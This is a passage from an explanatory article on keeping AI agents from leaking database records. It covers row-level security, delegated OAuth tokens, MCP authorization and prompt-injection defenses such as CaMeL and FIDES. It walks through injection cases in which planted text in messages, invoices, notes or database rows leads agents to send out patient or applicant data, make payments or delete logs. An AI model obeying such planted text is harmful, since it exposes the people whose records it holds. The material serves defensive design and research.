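ALTER TABLE blood_tests ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
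CREATE POLICY own_tests ON blood_tests
  FOR SELECT USING (patient_login = current_user);
```

Here `current_user` is the login under which the query runs. Suppose the table has three rows:

| patient_id | patient_login | test_date | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 | ana | 2026-03-03 | normal |
| 1024 | ana | 2026-09-14 | low iron |
| 1042 | ben | 2026-10-02 | high glucose |

The database tests each row against the policy before it applies any condition or function from the query, except functions guaranteed not to leak information. This order matters because the model may write almost any query. A row that fails the policy never reaches the rest of the query, so the query can't count it, sort by it or pass it to a function.

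Ana again mistypes her number, and the model writes the same query for the newest test of patient 1042. The result depends on the login:

| Query runs as | Rows that pass the policy | Rows returned |
|---|---|---|
| Service account, exempt from the policy | All three | 2026-10-02, high glucose |
| Service account, subject to the policy | None | None |
| ana | Ana's two | None |

Administrators can create the second case by switching on row-level security but leaving the assistant on its shared login. No row belongs to a patient with that login, so every patient gets an empty answer. The quick fix is to exempt the shared login from row-level security, as Supabase does with `service_role`, but that brings back Ben's result.

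In the third case, Ana gets nothing for patient 1042 and her September result for patient 1024. If the model left out the patient number, she would get her own latest test. Even if she persuaded the model that she is Ben, the query would still run as `ana`.

The filter hides rows silently, which can mislead honest people. If Ana mistypes, the assistant will probably tell her that there are no test results. A manager who asks for an average gets the average of only the rows they may see, with no warning that others exist. PostgreSQL has a setting for backups that raises an error instead of returning a filtered result, because a backup with missing rows could be disastrous. A developer could at least have the assistant state that its totals cover only the records the asker may see.

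A policy can also consult other tables, which makes it possible to limit the nurse to the patients on her ward:

```
USING (patient_id IN
  (SELECT patient_id FROM ward_list WHERE nurse = current_user))
```

The model can now query any patient number, and the database returns rows only for her forty patients. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, such lookups can leak data when an administrator removes someone's access and edits a record in the same step. If that person is reading the record at that moment, they may see the new text under their old permission. That window is very short, so an out-of-date ward list would probably leak more.

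### Getting the identity into the session

The most direct method is to give each person a database login. In the setup Oracle describes, the user signs in through the company's identity service, the MCP server works in that user's context, and the database accepts a token from the same sign-in. This suits a company with a few thousand employees, but a website with a million customers would have to manage a million logins.

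The alternative is to connect under a shared login and then identify the user. The database company Actian's MCP server runs each query as the authenticated user by default. Telemetry's *Postgres row level security in practice* describes another method, the session-context pattern, which stores the user's ID number in a variable that the policy reads.

Both methods need care with pooled connections. Opening a database connection takes time, so web applications keep a pool of open ones and lend each to whichever request comes next. If the code sets Ana's identity for the whole connection and doesn't clear it, the next person to use that connection may get Ana's records. This leak doesn't involve the model, and a developer testing alone would never see it. The pattern in Telemetry's guide uses the `SET LOCAL` command, which keeps the identity only until the current transaction ends. If the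 code then doesn't set an identity for the next asker, the policy has nothing to match, and that person gets no records instead of Ana's.

Letting the model write its own SQL adds another risk, because its statements run in the same session that holds the asker's identity. If the database lets one of them change the identity variable or switch the login, the model controls the asker's identity again. The application has to set the identity, and the database has to refuse any query that tries to change it.

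### Views, columns and tools

A view is a stored query that people can read like a table. An administrator can give the assistant access to a view of selected rows and columns and withdraw its access to the underlying table.

Google sells a version of this for AlloyDB, its PostgreSQL-compatible database. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* recommends it for queries from untrusted sources, such as those a model writes. The view has a gap for the asker's identity, which at the clinic might look like this:

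```
CREATE VIEW my_tests WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT test_date, result FROM blood_tests
WHERE patient_id = $@asker_id;
```

The application sends the model's query and the value for its placeholder separately, as with a parameterized query. Developers usually parameterize a query they trust because they distrust the value, but here they trust the value, which comes from the login, and distrust the query.

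Google's example is an airline passenger who asks, "Where is my bag?" However the passenger words the question, the query can return only rows with that passenger's customer number. The application uses one database login for all passengers. Google Cloud's *Secure and control access to application data using parameterized secure views* uses an example table with six luggage scans, each for a different customer. The application's login gets "permission denied" if it queries the table directly. Through the view, with customer number 303, it can reach only one row, for bag 106. The view also leaves out three of the table's six columns.

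The database must also stop a query from supplying its own value. According to Google Cloud's *Manage application data security using AlloyDB parameterized secure views*, a query can't call the same interface again with another customer number, change settings, or insert, update or delete data. By default, it also can't retrieve the database's plan for running a query, because such plans can give clues about hidden data. Google offers the same views in its Cloud SQL service, and Google Cloud's *Overview of parameterized secure views in Cloud SQL* gives prompt injection as one reason to use them.

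With these views, the clinic could keep the flexibility of free SQL and still take the patient number from the login. But if a developer let the model write the whole call, including the value for the gap, the model could put 1042 there again. Google's *alloydb-ai-nl Tool* therefore strongly recommends values that the model can't see. Genkit's authenticated parameters are an example, and they can also carry the asker's organization number, which matters when several companies share one database.

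The billing clerk may see fees but not diagnoses, so the clinic needs rules about columns. PostgreSQL lets an administrator grant access to listed columns only. In the manual's example, a user who requests a whole table of accounts, including password hashes, gets an error, but can get the rows by naming only permitted columns. The error is useful to an agent, which can drop the forbidden column and try again or explain the refusal to the clerk.

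Column masking returns the column with its values blanked or partly hidden, such as by showing only the last four digits of a phone number. Oracle's *Autonomous Database Select AI data security* describes row and column policies that also apply to model-written queries. Masking lets more queries run than column permissions do, but a total calculated from masked values will be wrong. A mask that changes only what appears in the answer can also still reveal the hidden values. If the clerk can ask for all patients whose diagnosis is diabetes, the list of names reveals their diagnosis even with that column blank.

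A read-only login is simpler than any of these, and Google Cloud advises using one for any application that doesn't need to write data. But it would still let Ana read Ben's row.

### How the filter fails

In PostgreSQL, superusers and roles with an exemption skip row-level security. A table's owner normally skips it too, unless the owner chooses to be subject to it. A small team can accidentally have the assistant use the same login that created the tables. The assistant can then read every row, even though the policies look correct. A useful test is to sign in to the assistant as Ana and ask for Ben's result.

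Google Cloud notes that policies on a table may not automatically apply to views built on it, so an old reporting view of the blood tests might still show everyone's results.

Policies can be wrong as well. By default, PostgreSQL shows a row if any policy allows it. Suppose receptionists need to see all blood tests, so a developer adds a policy whose condition is `true` but forgets to limit it to receptionists. PostgreSQL applies a policy without a named role to everybody, so Ana can now read the whole table. Her own correct policy is still there but no longer limits what she sees. An administrator can prevent this with a "restrictive" policy, which every row must pass even if other policies allow it.

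Some checks also bypass the policies by design. If two patients can't register with the same email address, the database has to compare a new address with all existing ones, including those the asker can't see. An agent that registers patients could reveal that someone is already a patient by reporting that the address is taken.

Even a correct filter doesn't limit what people can infer from the rows they may see.

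### Tokens issued on a user's behalf

The agent, the MCP server and the database are often separate services, so software has to pass Ana's identity from one to the next. The usual standard is OAuth. Ana signs in at an authorization server, which issues an access token, a credential that expires and is valid for certain uses. The token can also specify its audience, the service that should accept it.

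An extension from 2020, OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), lets a service trade the token it received for a new one that it can use at the next service. *Delegation Without Trust* describes it as a way to record the chain of delegation in the token. At the clinic, the new token might contain:

```
{ "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "clinic-assistant" },
  "aud": "clinic-database",
  "scope": "tests:read" }
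```

The first line identifies Ana, whose permissions apply, and `act` identifies the software acting for her. This is an "on behalf of" token. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token names only Ana. The database would apply the same permissions in both cases, but with impersonation it couldn't distinguish Ana's requests from the assistant's.

The scope in the last line, `tests:read`, is a weak limit because it doesn't specify whose tests can be read. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary OAuth scopes also don't express a task's purpose, which documents it needs or when it is finished. The database still needs a policy that compares the name in the token with each row, and the exchange makes that name reliable.

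### What MCP requires

Authorization is still optional in the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, which WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, described as current in September. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires servers that do use authorization to accept only tokens issued for them, and still bans them from forwarding those tokens to other services.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives reasons for this ban. A forwarded token can bypass limits that the server should apply, someone with a stolen token could use the server to extract data, and the second service's logs may show the wrong source for a request.

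The specification leaves open how a server should get a database token on Ana's behalf. *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, cites an open request to add token exchange to MCP and describes companies as improvising in the meantime. Among database vendors, Exasol offers "token passthrough" as one option, and Neo4j's *From Identity Vacuum to Identity Driven Access Control* recommends a server that acts as "a transparent pipe" for the user's token. Both designs appear to conflict with MCP's ban on forwarding tokens. But a forwarded token is far better than a service account for keeping Ana out of Ben's records, because the database can identify who is asking. Token exchange gives the same protection without making one token valid for both the server and the database.

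Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense than Hardy did, to mean an MCP server that connects many applications to an outside service under a single identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may skip the approval screen, and a malicious application can benefit from consent the user gave to a different application. The server must therefore ask for consent separately for each application.

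This is a confused deputy problem, but the rule covers which applications may connect, so a server could follow it and still give Ben's result to Ana.

The specification allows a check on individual records. A server can refuse a call and list the scopes the call needs, which may depend on the values in it. The application then requests the new scopes together with the ones it already had, so an agent's permissions can grow during a long session. Another recent addition, the Model Context Protocol's enterprise extension, lets a company decide centrally which servers its employees can reach, but not which rows they can read there.

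### Where agents lose the asker's identity

Surapani and colleagues applied their requirements to three arrangements, using specifications and vendor documentation rather than running systems. They put the third arrangement together themselves as an illustration.

| | MCP server with OAuth | Amazon Bedrock Agents | Agents of two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity that gets checked | Client and server | The agent's service role | Only the neighboring agent |
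| Human asker carried to the end | No | No | No |
| Permissions shrink at each handoff | No | No | The receiver can't verify it |

The verdict on MCP is too harsh for the first step, since under MCP's security guide, servers should take the user's ID from the token. It is fair for later steps, which MCP's rules don't cover. On Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building agents, every call can be traced to the agent's role but not to the person who asked. When one Bedrock agent calls another, it uses the role's permissions rather than a subset of the permissions the user delegated. The review finds the same pattern at Google and Microsoft.

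Surapani and colleagues describe how this happens. A user asks for a summary of some invoices, and one of them contains text requesting a payment. The main agent passes the payment request to a finance agent but leaves out the rule that the task is read-only. The finance agent has its own valid credential, so the payment service accepts the call. A laboratory agent at the clinic could return Ben's result in the same way.

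The remedy is attenuation, in which each handoff passes on only part of the sender's permissions. Some tokens, such as macaroons, are designed for this. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it, but nobody can remove them. This is close to Hardy's preferred solution, because the permission is sent with the request.

*Delegation Without Trust*, dated August 31, looked for such protections in four popular frameworks. It tested LangGraph by running it with a script in place of a model, CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting their code, and MCP by reading its specification. By default, the first three had none of the eight protections on the paper's list, which includes tracing each action to a person and making access decisions outside the model. This agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit of per-call checks. MCP fully provided only one of the eight, short-lived tokens. The paper rates MCP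 twice, and the two ratings disagree on three of the eight protections, so its finer gradings deserve little weight.

The paper also presents a broker, a program between agents and tools that issues a narrower token at each handoff and checks it before every call. In 2,000 simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent could take all 8,100 when the agents shared one credential, and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The lower figure mostly reflects the design, since the broker allows only the actions a scenario delegated, and the scenarios delegated about that many. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, as a working signature check should.

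The paper's claim to block confused deputies is too broad, because the broker can only stop actions outside the narrowed permission. If Dana's assistant is allowed to read the patient list, planted text can still get it to do so. The tests didn't use a language model, and the authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The timing results are more informative. A check took about 2.6 millionths of a second and an exchange took 5.4, so computing time is not the obstacle, although a real exchange would add a trip over the network.

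Good designs also don't help if companies don't use them. The paper cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers reachable online. More than 40% offered their tools without any authentication. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one flaw in how they implemented it.

Standards for agent identity are still at an early stage. In the US, a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper that lists authentication, reliable attribution and governance as gaps, according to Surapani and colleagues. In mid-August they found no standard, or combination of standards, that covered the whole chain from person to record. The closest draft was an individual submission to the internet's standards body that no working group had adopted. The problem is worse between companies because neither side controls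 the other's agents, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure.

### Absent, anonymous and powerful askers

Per-user permissions assume that a known person is asking and that this person's permissions are a sensible limit. Several common cases don't fit.

If Dana's summary of new messages runs at six in the morning, before she arrives, nobody is signed in. The clinic could store a refresh token, which lets software obtain new access tokens while the user is away. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July version of MCP documents how applications can request refresh tokens for long tasks. With a stored token, the job would have only Dana's permissions, but Surapani and colleagues warn that a token can stay valid after the task has ended or the user has changed the instructions.

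The clinic could also give the job its own login. This is safer if no other job uses that login and it can read only the table of messages. A single "automation" login shared by every scheduled job would create the same problem as the service account.

A visitor who hasn't logged in has no identity for a policy to check. PostgreSQL's default of showing no rows is a good starting point, and the clinic can then allow access to tables with public information such as opening hours. This is harder when a company wants to help such visitors with their own records, as Meta did for people locked out of Instagram. Ordinary code then has to establish who they are, for example by sending a passcode to the address already on file, before it gives the database a customer number.

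Some employees, like Dana, are allowed to see almost everything, so the database would not stop her assistant from fetching those records if planted text told it to. Restrictive policies can help. In PostgreSQL's example, an administrator sees every row when connected from the machine itself but none when connected over the network. The clinic could similarly hide blood tests from any session the assistant opens, whoever is asking. Planted text could then no longer reach the results through Dana's assistant, but she would have to look them up in the clinic's ordinary records program instead of asking the assistant.

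### Logs that name the asker

Under a shared login, the database logs every query as coming from the service account. To find out who saw Ben's result, the clinic would have to match query times with chat times. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The survey doesn't support their inference that accountability is missing in about three-quarters of deployments, because the 28% excludes organizations that can trace actions in most of their environments but not all.

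When Ana's identity reaches the database, the log can show that she asked for patient 1042 and got no rows. The clinic has to record the request because row-level security raises no error when it hides a row. Someone trying thousands of patient numbers would produce thousands of successful queries with empty results. A monitor that checks only for "forbidden" errors would miss them, so it should also check for long runs of empty results.

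The name in the log can also be misleading. If planted text causes the assistant to fetch the patient list, the log shows Dana's name, even though she asked only for a summary. A token that names both Dana and the assistant at least shows that software made the request. Oracle's design similarly gives the database session separate values for the database user and the authenticated identity.

To establish what happened, an investigator would also need Dana's original request and the text the model had read. Surapani and colleagues propose recording the task, the chain of delegation, the inputs and outputs of each tool call, and the decision of each access check. Even a signed record shows only that someone's key granted a permission, not that the person wanted this particular action.

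Such a detailed log would contain patients' data, so it would need its own access rules. It would also need protection from the agent, because an attacker could instruct an agent with write access to its own log to delete the evidence of the attack. NIST's concept paper calls for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

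## Can an agent be designed so that injected text cannot send records out?

Even if the system enforces Dana's permissions, a stranger's message can get her assistant to send out the patient list, because Dana is allowed to read the list. Siu and colleagues point out that what matters is whose instruction led to the action. A login doesn't record that. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorized.

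Training and filters make a model less likely to follow injected instructions. Because it may still follow them sometimes, other designs restrict what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text.

### Dropping to the writer's permissions

The simplest restriction, which David C quotes from Willison and Bista, is that an agent processing someone's text keeps only that person's privileges.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer support tickets, and a customer writes about a late parcel. Before the model reads the ticket, the software around it opens a new session with that customer's permissions. The agent can look up the customer's own orders and reply on the ticket. If the ticket also contains an instruction to collect other customers' addresses, the database returns no rows, as it would if the customer had logged in and asked. Under this rule, the agent in the Supabase demonstration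 could not have read the table of credentials, even though a developer was asking.

The session has to start with an empty conversation, because records the agent fetched earlier would still be in the text the model reads. The agent should also handle each ticket separately. If it reads twenty customers' tickets at once, it should keep only the permissions that all twenty share, which don't cover anyone's private records.

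The rule is harder to apply when the writer is unknown. A ticket may quote an email from someone else, and anyone can fill in the clinic's contact form. The clinic's software could pass the form messages to an assistant with only an anonymous visitor's permissions. That assistant could summarize the messages but couldn't check whether a sender is already a patient.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change data or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing who wrote the text. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property is broader because it includes changing data.

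For the shop's support agent, the options would be:

| Property removed | What the agent can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Look up records and act on requests from staff | Read customers' tickets |
| Private data | Read tickets and reply with public information | Look up an order |
| Changes and outside contact | Read tickets and records, and draft replies | Send a reply without a person |

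The last option is probably the most practical, since a support worker can send the draft. But the rule is stricter than necessary for the late parcel. An agent that reads a ticket, looks up that customer's order and replies has all three properties, so the rule requires supervision. If the agent has only the customer's permissions, however, it can show the customer only what they are already allowed to see.

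Meta also allows an agent to switch between options during a session. For example, the agent could browse the internet first, then lose its outside connections before opening internal systems. The loss has to be permanent, because an agent that regained its connections could send out what it had read in those systems.

In a discussion thread, *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to applying the label "safe" to the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change data. A support agent with no private data could still damage whatever it can edit. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and a way to avoid the worst consequences, but not all of them.

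### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter principle, that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action that could do harm. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can guarantee this with current models, so each of their six patterns limits the tasks an agent can do.

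| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content passed to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
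| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the text | Change the content the second model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | Change the content the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the reply if it is in the results |

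With map-reduce, a separate model could read each message from the clinic's contact form and answer only whether the sender wants an appointment. Ordinary code would count the answers. Planted text could get its own message counted wrongly, but could not affect the others or reach the patient list.

### An SQL agent that never reads the rows

One of the ten case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is an agent that uses SQL databases to answer questions, such as how salaries are distributed in a department. It picks the tables it needs, writes a query, and then writes Python code to analyze the results or draw a chart. It can revise and repeat these steps until it judges the answer sufficient. The attacker may be the person asking, another agent that calls this one, or someone who can write to the database.

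The first design gives the agent full access to the database and lets it run any code. People who don't know SQL can then explore the data, but planted text could lead the agent to extract or alter data, or to run harmful code. The developers would have to put a check at each connection between parts of the system, and many of these checks would be models that an attacker could also fool.

The second design prevents any model from reading what the database returns. The model writes the query and the analysis code in advance, and ordinary software runs both, so an instruction hidden in a row is treated as ordinary data. The agent can still answer a question with one query and a chart, but it can't decide from the results that it needs another table. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that adding a step to judge whether the answer is sufficient could make an attack possible again. The asker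 can still attack the model directly.

The third design runs the Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. The agent keeps all its useful functions, but the analysis or the chart can still show records the asker shouldn't see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider SQL less dangerous to run than Python, partly because databases have their own access rights.

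In the last design, the user approves each transfer of data, or classifiers inspect it. Approvals quickly become impractical because their number grows with every question, repetition and database request. Classifiers can miss attacks and block legitimate requests.

The second and third designs work well together for questions about numbers. They would not help Dana, because a model has to read the messages to summarize them. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects more broadly that such patterns restrict agents to queries developers have written in advance. That is true of the action selector but not of this case study, where the model writes a new query for each question, although the agent can no longer learn from the rows.

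### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, lets a model read untrusted text but keeps that model away from the tools. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to summarize the morning's messages and email the summary to Omar, the practice manager. A planning model sees her request and the list of tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

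```
messages = get_new_messages()
summary = reader_model("Summarize these", messages)
send_email(to="omar@clinic.example", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the messages and gives them to the reader model, which has no tools and can only return text. The interpreter stores that text under the name `summary` without showing it to the planning model. If a message contains an instruction to fetch the patient list, the instruction may well change the text that the reader model returns, but no line of the program fetches the list.

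Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that his 2023 proposal, the dual LLM pattern, separated the two models in this way but left a gap. In DeepMind's example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the reader model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the reader model to return a different address, so the agent emails the document to the attacker even though its plan was correct.

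To close this gap, CaMeL labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code receives the tool's name, the values and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). For Bob's document, the labels would show that the address came from notes other people can edit, so the policy could refuse the call or ask the user to approve the address.

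The capabilities in CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") are labels on data, whereas Hardy's were references that gave permission to use a resource. In both designs, the information needed to decide whether to allow an action stays attached to the data or the reference.

### Combining labels

A value that the agent computes from several sources needs a label that is safe for all of them. If any source is untrusted, so is the result. Only people who may read every source may read the result, so for two sources x and y,

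readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

The agent may send the result only if

recipients ⊆ readers(result).

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. After the agent has read both emails, the people permitted to read its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could reply to him.

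The same calculation protects the patient list. Only staff may read the list, so only staff may read anything the agent computes from it, and the policy would block the agent from sending the result to a stranger.

### CaMeL's results

These designs are usually tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work, banking, travel booking and messaging while exposed to text planted to divert them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare ten defenses on five models. The attacking program rewrote its text over six rounds, and the only feedback it received each time was whether the attack had worked.

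CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. PIGuard, a filter, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% succeeded after the program adapted them. Rewording an attack doesn't help in the same way against CaMeL, because its checks depend on where data came from, not how the text sounds. Ma and colleagues add that this holds only if the policies are written correctly.

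The researchers also found two defenses, Progent and ROPE, that interfered less with ordinary tasks. These defenses reduced the completion rate for those tasks by at most seven percentage points, but neither stopped every attack. Several of the researchers had created ROPE.

CaMeL tends to fail on tasks where the user leaves the choice of actions to someone else's text. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, whoever wrote the list chooses the actions, and a program fixed before the list is read can't include them. These requests are also the most dangerous. Without a defense, GPT-4o-mini followed fixed planted instructions in 87.5% of such cases, compared with at most 63.9% when the user had specified the action. Some of the tasks CaMeL loses are therefore ones an agent shouldn't do unsupervised anyway.

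CaMeL is also significantly slower than filters and defensive prompts, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because the planning model has to write a whole program instead of a single tool call.

*CaMeLoT* adds a check before the program runs. Software maps every path the program could take, then tests each path against rules such as "never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of the problem and can repair the program before any tool runs. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs. Nikolaou and colleagues also keep CaMeL's checks during the run, because some values are unknown until then.

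### When one agent instructs another

Companies often divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked the main agent to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The second agent queried the database, and the third sent messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database.

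The planted text did not change the first two agents' programs, because their planning models never saw the rows. But the main agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as its user's instruction and added an email sending the applicants' details to an outside address.

The agents ran without policies. A policy that checked only where the address came from might still have allowed the email, since the address now appeared in a trusted request. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have blocked it.

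Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired the system by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the receiving planning model never reads the data. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repair. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is small on average, but an attacker who knew how the agents pass work along would target the weakness that the repair fixes. The agents also completed fewer tasks with the repair, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. That suggests Ma and colleagues, whose five main models were mostly small, might have found smaller losses with larger ones.

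### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) is more flexible than CaMeL because the agent can choose its next step after seeing some of the results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how, when a tool returns text that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, have a model without tools process it, or open it. Opening it makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks any action that could do harm.

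FIDES can also reveal a very small part of the text. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to add an appointment to the calendar if a message requests one. The model without tools may answer only yes or no, so the planning model learns a single bit. If the answer is yes, a second question extracts the date and name and puts them straight into the calendar. Planted text could create a false appointment, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to fetch the patient list. (The published tests did not use restricted answers, so they give no evidence of how well this works.)

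In those tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o. With FIDES's variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, about as many as with the best defense that relied on a model's judgment. No attacks succeeded once the checks were added. Hiding the text in variables was not enough because the agent could still open it and keep working.

The labels in this experiment were better than a company could expect. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they couldn't miss a field that mattered in the test. A company has to work out, before anyone attacks, which fields outsiders can write in.

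The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked.

| Environment | Unprotected agent | Same agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent with the same checks. But it completed about 34 points fewer than the unprotected agent. Many of the failures were intended, such as refusing to make a payment on instructions found in a file. Others occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, helped with these, and completion in the travel environment rose from 41% to 68%.

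CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user as trusted, and FIDES normally doesn't check the final answer to the user. If the database returned Ben's result to Ana's assistant, FIDES would let her read it, so the clinic would still need the database to enforce her permissions.

### Asking a person

When a policy check blocks a call, an agent can ask the user for approval instead of giving up. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier tests, including those of FIDES, overstated how much label checks limit an agent. The tests counted only the tasks that a protected agent finished without approval, but let the unprotected agent act freely. The researchers point out that many products already require approval before important actions. Labels can reduce the number of approvals, because the agent has to ask only when a call would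 break a policy.

The researchers also built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that gives the planning model the labels and policies so that it can account for them in its plans. The table shows their AgentDojo results with o3-mini. Approvals are totals over the tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every important action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
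| Basic with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%).

Prudentia reduces the number of approvals by asking the user to trust a piece of text. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who overlooks a planted instruction in the email also approves any actions it causes.

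No attack succeeded against any of these agents, partly because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would always reject a harmful action. They warn that frequent approval requests lead people to approve actions without looking, but they did not measure how often this happens. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that even a careful user may miss data hidden in an email as characters that don't print. Approval is also harder by voice than on a screen, and there may be nobody to ask when a job runs overnight.

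People should pay more attention to each request if they get fewer of them, but the request also has to contain the right facts. A request that reads "Send this email?" gives Dana little information. Microsoft suggests showing where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to the information. Dana would probably notice if the request showed that someone outside the clinic was about to receive the patient list.

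### Labels in products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES as experimental. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has experimental support for it, but users must switch it on and it doesn't yet cover all tools. GitHub's MCP server can attach labels to its results, and Microsoft plans to propose a common label format for MCP. Microsoft has not published figures on how many companies use these features.

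By default, the Agent Framework treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If the clinic's developers forgot to label the database tool, planted text would count as trusted and patients' records as public, so the checks would allow the leak they are meant to prevent. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabeled data should count as untrusted instead.

GitHub's server labels files and issues from private repositories as private and trusted. That may be reasonable for code that only colleagues can edit, but a private customer database contains a lot of text written by strangers. The clinic would have to label each column separately, marking message text as untrusted and arrival times as trusted.

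Somebody also has to write the policies and update them. DeepMind's researchers called this a limitation of CaMeL. Willison is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he finds them difficult himself after two decades in the field. A developer could write them for the clinic's staff, but would have to revise them whenever someone adds a tool or a column.

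Labels can also spread too far. In the Agent Framework, one untrusted message normally makes the rest of the run untrusted, even if later steps don't depend on it. *Sightline* (2026) calls this "label creep" and removes the unnecessary labels by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call. In its tests, none of 34 attack calls got past a policy that blocked untrusted data. But the method also removed the labels from a small share of the inputs that mattered, so it replaces a firm rule with an estimate. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) keeps the rule and instead relaxes the ban on tools, so a model that has read untrusted data may still make any call the labels permit.

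### Limiting where data can go

An operator can limit an agent's destinations even without labels. The shop's software could address every reply to the customer who opened the ticket, so the model never supplies a recipient. For web addresses, Meta recommends that an agent with private data visit only links returned by trusted sources, never addresses it has constructed, which blocks hiding records in the address of an image or link. Microsoft's design treats links to any site not on a list as public channels, so the agent can't include private data in them.

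Such a list can fail when nobody maintains it, as happened with Salesforce's expired domain. A list of web addresses also doesn't cover places in the company's own software that data can leave through, such as the support ticket in the Supabase demonstration. The operator therefore has to treat every field an outsider can see as a destination, and that outsider as one of its recipients.

An agent's actions can reveal information even if it sends no records. If the clinic's agent sends a standard reply only to people who are already patients, anyone who receives one learns that the address belongs to a patient. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because preventing it would rule out too many useful actions. The clinic could avoid it by sending everyone the same reply.

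### False content in a permitted answer

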